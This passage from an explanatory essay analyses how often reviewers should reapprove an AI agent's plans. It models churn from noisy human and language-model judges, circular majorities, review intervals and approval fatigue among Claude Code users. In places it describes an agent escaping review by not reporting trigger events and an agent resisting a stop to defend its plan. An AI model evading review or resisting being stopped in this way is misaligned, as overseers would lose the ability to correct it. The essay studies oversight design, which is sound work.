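Pan and colleagues found evidence of this second effect, although they measured the influence of the old management, not staggered boards. New chief executives were less inclined to sell their predecessors' poorly performing businesses if they had belonged to the old management or if the old managers kept a strong presence on the board. Ronald Masulis, Cong Wang and Fei Xie reported in 2007 that stock market reactions to acquisitions were worse when the acquiring firm had more takeover defences. By contrast, Martijn Cremers, Lubomir Litov and Simone Sepe found in 2017 that adopting a staggered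 board was associated with higher value at firms where long-term research or relationships with partners mattered more. Firms choose their own defences, so neither pattern proves that the defences were the cause.

Pan and colleagues suggest that firms might benefit from replacing their chief executives regularly, because a newcomer can correct errors that the incumbent won't admit. Evidence from the schools in Brazil shows how harmful such a policy could be if each newcomer also replaced people far down the organization. Akhtari and colleagues accept that a new government may work better with senior officials it has chosen, but they see less reason for it to choose the teachers.

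## Repeated approval of an AI agent's plans

In a *reapproval cycle*, reviewers reassess an AI agent's plan at regular intervals, possibly as often as every hour, and the agent may continue only if they accept the plan again. Each review is a chance to correct the agent, but reviewers may also reverse its work because of noise in their judgments, short horizons or a change in who is reviewing.

### Proposing, judging and carrying out

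Eric Drexler, of the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, has proposed an arrangement that he calls the *open agency model*. It divides the work as follows:

1. People give a goal to several generative models, which propose different plans.
2. Independent critics compare the plans and help to select one.
3. Agents with limited tasks, budgets and schedules carry out the plan in small steps.
4. Independent monitors check the results and guide revisions of the plan.

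These are roles, so one powerful model could fill several of them. Drexler contrasts an open agency with a single agent that plans in secret and may defend its goals against change. In an open agency, the goals are only prompts, which people can rewrite, and the agency routinely discards most proposals.

Discarding a proposal wastes little effort if nobody has started work on it. Drexler doesn't specify how often reviewers should reopen a plan, or whether a plan in progress should have any advantage over a new one. If it has none, the openness to new proposals that makes the agency easy to correct could also make it erratic.

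Some current products work partly this way. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can present a plan for the user to accept or reject and can ask permission for individual actions. Researchers have measured how consistent reviewers are and how often users approve such requests. The effect that inconsistent reviewers would have on a plan over many reviews is inferred from those measurements.

### Two equal plans and a noisy judge

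Suppose an agent has to move a shop's customer records to a new database. It has two equally good plans, and work done on one is useless for the other. Every morning the reviewers score both plans afresh, with independent errors, and adopt the one that scores higher. The agent finishes a plan once the reviewers have chosen it five mornings in a row.

Let $s$ be the chance that the incumbent plan survives a review. Each attempt lasts $1 + s + s^2 + s^3 + s^4$ reviews on average and succeeds with probability $s^5$, so the expected number of reviews is

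$$\frac{1 - s^5}{s^5\,(1-s)}.$$

With equal plans and no margin, $s = \tfrac12$ and the job takes 62 reviews. Now let the reviewers replace the incumbent only if the other plan scores higher by a set margin, measured in standard deviations of the judged difference:

| Margin | Reviews to finish, plans equal | Reviews before a plan better by one standard deviation takes over |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62 | 1.2 |
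| 1 | 8.6 | 2 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 44 |

A margin of two standard deviations removes nearly all the waste, but it also delays the switch to a better plan, as the last column shows. A plan that is better by one standard deviation replaces the current one only if noise adds at least one more, which happens at 16 per cent of reviews. There is therefore a 42 per cent chance that the worse plan stays in place through all five reviews and is completed. A plan better by three standard deviations would still take over after 1.2 reviews on average.

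The figure of 62 reviews also depends on the reviewers ignoring progress. If they compared plans only by the work remaining, and the incumbent plan's lead grew by half a standard deviation with each review it survived, the job would take about 9 reviews even without a margin.

New proposals make the problem worse. If reviewers compare the current plan with three new, equally good ones at every review, they keep it only one time in four, and the job takes 1,364 reviews. Requiring a new plan to win by a margin of two standard deviations cuts this to 6. A language model can write three plans in moments, so reviewers may well see new ones every time. New plans may also look better than they are, because work on the current plan has exposed its problems and nobody has yet found theirs. This biases the comparison towards new plans, so a margin based on noise alone could be too small.

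### How inconsistent reviewers are

The programme chairs of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, have twice tested how often two committees agree about the same papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the 2021 test, in which two independent committees reviewed the same 882 papers. They disagreed about 23.0 per cent of them, compared with 35.1 per cent if they had accepted the same share at random. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6 per cent.

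The first experiment, in 2014, gave similar figures. The two committees disagreed on 25.9 per cent of 166 papers, and one rejected 49.5 per cent of the papers the other accepted. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), the organizers' account, describes how they split the reviewers into two groups at random, so the disagreement didn't come from a deliberate difference between the committees.

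Many of these papers were close calls. If disagreements over papers that a committee had marked as borderline are counted as agreement, the 2021 disagreement rate falls from 23 to 16 per cent. But on 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite decisions. Choosing only the best papers would have made the outcome more arbitrary. If the conference had accepted only papers recommended for talks or "spotlights", the other committee would have rejected 88.8 per cent of them. An agency that picks one plan out of many could find its choice similarly arbitrary.

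The two committees' average scores correlated at 0.586. If their errors were independent, the noise in a committee's score was about 0.84 times as large as the real spread in quality. A margin of two standard deviations of the noise in the judged difference would then be 2.4 times the spread in quality, and only about one rival in twenty would really be that much better than the incumbent. With reviewers this noisy, collecting more opinions would be better than relying on a large margin.

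Language models used as judges also give inconsistent verdicts. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, had three models judge the same pairs of conversations three times. The most consistent, Qwen 3, reached the same verdict all three times in only 61.3 per cent of cases.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models to compare pairs of good answers, 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6 per cent of the verdicts went against the model's own majority. This flip rate was zero for about a third of the questions and above 20 per cent for another 28 per cent. In the database example, a judge with a flip rate of 13.6 per cent would take about 9 reviews to let either plan finish, and one with a flip rate of 40 per cent would take about 44.

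Yagubyan deliberately chose answers of similar quality, so the judges would probably flip less often between plans that differ clearly. Noise also mattered most near a tie in *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests for models in the German public sector. The uncertainty from rerunning its judge was about as large as the typical gap between neighbouring models in the ranking, but small compared with the full range.

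These judges are also much weaker than the frontier models of 2026, and Haldar and Hockenmaier found that newer and larger models gave more consistent judgments when they evaluated the same summaries repeatedly. But comparing two short answers is easier than comparing two plans for a week's work.

A judge can be consistent and still be wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), one small model gave the same score three times in 97.3 per cent of cases, but it agreed less well with people than another that did so in 92.3 per cent. A judge that always makes the same mistake causes no churn, and it may keep a bad plan going indefinitely. Turning off the randomness in Qwen 3's output left its accuracy on the summaries at about 79 per cent, while taking the majority of three random runs raised it to 80.6. Yagubyan's judges needed 11 runs on average for the majority to have a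 95 per cent probability of matching the verdict of all 50 runs.

### Changing judges and short horizons

Yagubyan's two judges reached the same majority verdict on 76 per cent of the questions. On the other 24 per cent, a system that alternated between them would tend to reverse its plan at every handover. Running each judge more times wouldn't prevent this, because the judges have different preferences and repetition only makes each preference clearer. Researchers have observed such reversals in firms and towns after changes of leader, but for AI agents this is still an inference.

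When Yagubyan reworded the judge's instructions without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in 25 per cent of the cases tested. A developer who tidies up a prompt between two reviews may therefore change the verdict without noticing. The order of the options can also matter. One judge preferred the answer labelled as first on 72 per cent of the questions, so a system that always listed the incumbent plan first could give it a hidden advantage of unknown size.

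Reviewers can also keep a useful plan from starting by looking only as far as the next review. Suppose moving the records produces nothing useful until the fifth day, while patching the old database brings a small improvement every day. Reviewers who ask each morning what a plan will deliver by the next morning will always choose another patch, so the move never starts. Similarly, Lattimore and Hutter's agent with a two-step window never collected its reward. It is again an inference that real approval schemes have this effect. Reviewers can avoid it by counting a plan's expected value at completion.

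### Majorities that go round in a circle

Reviewers can keep reversing a plan even if none of them ever makes an error or changes their mind. Suppose three reviewers rank plans A, B and C as follows:

| Reviewer | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Plan A is in progress. At the first review, somebody proposes plan C, and reviewers 2 and 3 prefer it, so C replaces A. At the next review, reviewers 1 and 2 vote to replace C with B. Then reviewers 1 and 3 vote to replace B with A. Whichever plan is in force, a majority of the reviewers prefers another.

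The marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. If three reviewers ranked three plans at random, a cycle would occur in one case in 18. Real reviewers don't rank plans at random, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

Requiring unanimity for a replacement would end the cycle here, but a smaller supermajority may not. With four plans and four reviewers whose rankings rotate in the same way, three of the four reviewers support each replacement in the cycle, so a two-thirds rule lets it continue.

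Another remedy is to have each reviewer score every plan and add up the scores. Totals can't form a cycle, because if A's total is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, A's must be higher than C's. With three points for first place, two for second and one for third, each plan above gets six points. A rule that keeps the current plan in a tie would then let the agent finish A. But the scores may change from one review to the next, which brings back the problem of noise.

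A single language model can also have circular preferences. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had GPT-4-Turbo compare the answers of three models in pairs. Its preferences were circular for about 4 per cent of the instructions when the models differed clearly in ability, and for 8.5 per cent when all three were similar. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo had circular preferences for 21 to 23 per cent, regardless of the gap in ability. The cycles disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the instructions, but an agent's reviewers judge only one plan at a time.

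*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that some scoring methods produced a negligible number of such inconsistencies compared with pairwise ranking. Letting the judge reason in writing before ranking a pair made it more accurate but less consistent. *Who can we trust?* (2026) combines the judgments of several models and gives more weight to those that appear reliable. This should reduce noise, but it can't remove a cycle among three reliable reviewers who want different things.

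### How long to wait between reviews

Less frequent reviews would cause fewer needless reversals, but faults would last longer. Suppose a review costs $c$ and has a chance $p$ of causing a needless reversal that wastes work worth $w$. Faults arise at a rate of $f$ per step, and each does damage $D$ per step until the next review. If reviews are $T$ steps apart, a fault lasts $T/2$ steps on average, so the average cost per step is

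$$\frac{c + pw}{T} + \frac{fDT}{2}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2\,(c + pw)}{fD}}.$$

Apart from the term $pw$, this rule has the same form as the one for an agent that loses only the time it spends deliberating. With $c = 1$, $p = 0.05$, $w = 20$ and $fD = 0.04$, the best interval is 10 steps. Ignoring churn removes $pw$ and shortens the interval to 7.1 steps, which raises the total cost by only 6 per cent.

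Churn matters much more when equally good rival plans are always available and there is no margin. Then $p = 0.5$, the best interval is 23 steps, and the cost per step is 0.94. A margin of two standard deviations lowers $p$ to 0.023, which shortens the best interval to 8.5 steps and reduces the cost per step to 0.34. So a margin can let people check an agent more often.

The formula assumes that every review finds every fault. If a review finds a fault with probability $q$, each miss lets the fault last another $T$ steps, so its average life becomes $T(1/q - \tfrac12)$. With $q = 0.5$, the best interval in the example falls from 10 steps to 5.8. This result holds only if $q$ stays the same when reviews become more frequent, and there is evidence that it doesn't.

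### What users of coding agents approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of requests to carry out an action but reject 39 per cent of the plans they see. Anthropic suspects that many people approve actions by reflex.

In a test by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests for approval. Only 13.6 per cent blocked it. About 17 per cent did so when it came early in a session, and about 5 per cent when it came after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic published these figures to support replacing manual approval with its own check. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful.

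If people reviewing plans tire in the same way, more frequent reviews could leave faults in place for longer. Suppose tripling the number of reviews lowered $q$ from 0.17 to 0.05. The average fault would then last 6.5 of the old intervals instead of 5.4.

Experienced users seem to rely less on approving each step. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), newer users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40 per cent. Interruptions also rise from 5 per cent of turns to about 9, where a turn is the stretch of work between the agent's start and its next stop. Experienced users may be watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong, which is closer to reviewing in response to events than on a schedule.

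Claude classified 32 per cent of user interruptions as giving missing technical context or corrections and only 5 per cent as changing the requirements, so most interruptions don't look like churn. When Claude stopped on its own, the most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of stops).

None of these figures gives the value of $p$. The 39 per cent figure doesn't distinguish first proposals from revisions to work already under way, and rejecting a first proposal wastes very little. To measure churn, a developer would have to record how often users replace an approved plan after work has begun, and whether the replacement turned out better.

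### Do the remedies protect bad plans?

One remedy is to show reviewers only what has changed since they last approved the plan. They have less to read, and the agent has to justify each change. However, if reviewers missed an error in the unchanged part, they may never see it again. Language-model planners that could see their last plan often corrected fewer of its errors, and human reviewers might behave similarly.

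Small changes can add up. If each of ten revisions raises the cost of a plan by 5 per cent, each may look acceptable on its own, but the final plan costs 63 per cent more than the first. Reviewers should therefore see how each revision differs from the originally approved plan as well as from the previous version, and reread the whole plan from time to time.

A margin for the incumbent protects mediocre plans (replaced after 6.3 reviews) more than terrible ones (replaced after 1.2). Better judgement reduces this protection. Using four independent judgements at each review instead of one halves the noise, so a margin of two standard deviations becomes half as large in absolute terms. The plan that had to wait 6.3 reviews then takes over after 2, while two equal plans still need only 5.4 reviews. But if the four judgements come from the same model, they may share mistakes, and the gain will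 be smaller.

Reviewers could also meet only after certain events, such as a failed test, an exceeded budget or a new instruction. Like other triggers, these would miss any problem that nobody had listed. If the agent is responsible for reporting the events, it can avoid a review by not reporting them. Claude Code has an automatic check, separate from the agent's own decision to ask, that hands approval back to the user after blocking three actions in a row or twenty in a session. A scheduled review at long intervals would catch some of the problems that both the agent and the check had missed.

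Removing these protections wouldn't guarantee that bad plans are easy to change. A reader commenting on Drexler's essay *The Open Agency Model* objected that systems made of many parts can also defend their goals, citing corporations and totalitarian regimes. The proposers, critics and executors in an open agency might, for instance, all come from the same model and share the same blind spot.

### Switching and stopping

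A margin applies to comparisons between the current plan and a rival, so it doesn't help when every available plan is bad. One reply to the charge of entrenchment is that the margin should govern switching plans but never stopping. Reviewers would have to show that another plan is better by the required amount before switching to it, but they could stop the current plan just by finding it unacceptable, without having an alternative. The margin is a rule for reviewers, and the agent has no say in either decision. An agent that treated the margin as a reason to resist being stopped would be defending its plan in the way that worries Drexler.

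This separation works only if stopping a plan doesn't reopen the choice of plan. Suppose the three reviewers with circular rankings must agree unanimously to replace a plan, but any one of them can stop it, after which a simple majority picks a new one. Reviewer 2 stops A, and C wins the vote against it. Reviewer 1 can then stop C, and B wins. The reviewers are cycling through the plans again, now with a pause before each change. To prevent this, the stopped plan should keep its margin when work resumes, unless the reason for the stop counts against the plan itself. If a monitor stopped the agent on a false alarm, for example, the agent should return to its old plan.

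The chance of at least one false alarm also rises with the number of reviews. If each review has a 2 per cent chance of stopping the agent by mistake, an agent that goes through 50 reviews has a 64 per cent chance of at least one mistaken stop. This may be acceptable if a stop delays the work by a few minutes, but people who lose a day's work each time will be tempted to remove the stop.

Stopping may not be safe either. If the agent halts with half the customer records in each database, the shop may be unable to take orders. A robot carrying a load can't simply switch off its motors. For jobs like these, stopping has to mean moving to a safe state, for example by restoring the old database, and the plan for doing that can fail. The reviewers should approve this plan before the work starts, while they still have time to examine it. They can also ask for points where the agent can halt without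 doing damage, though this may slow the job.

A reviewer could also misuse the power to stop plans by halting all but a favourite. Requiring a second signature before a stop would prevent this but delay stops in an emergency. A safer rule would let the stop take effect at once and have somebody else decide whether the halted plan may resume.
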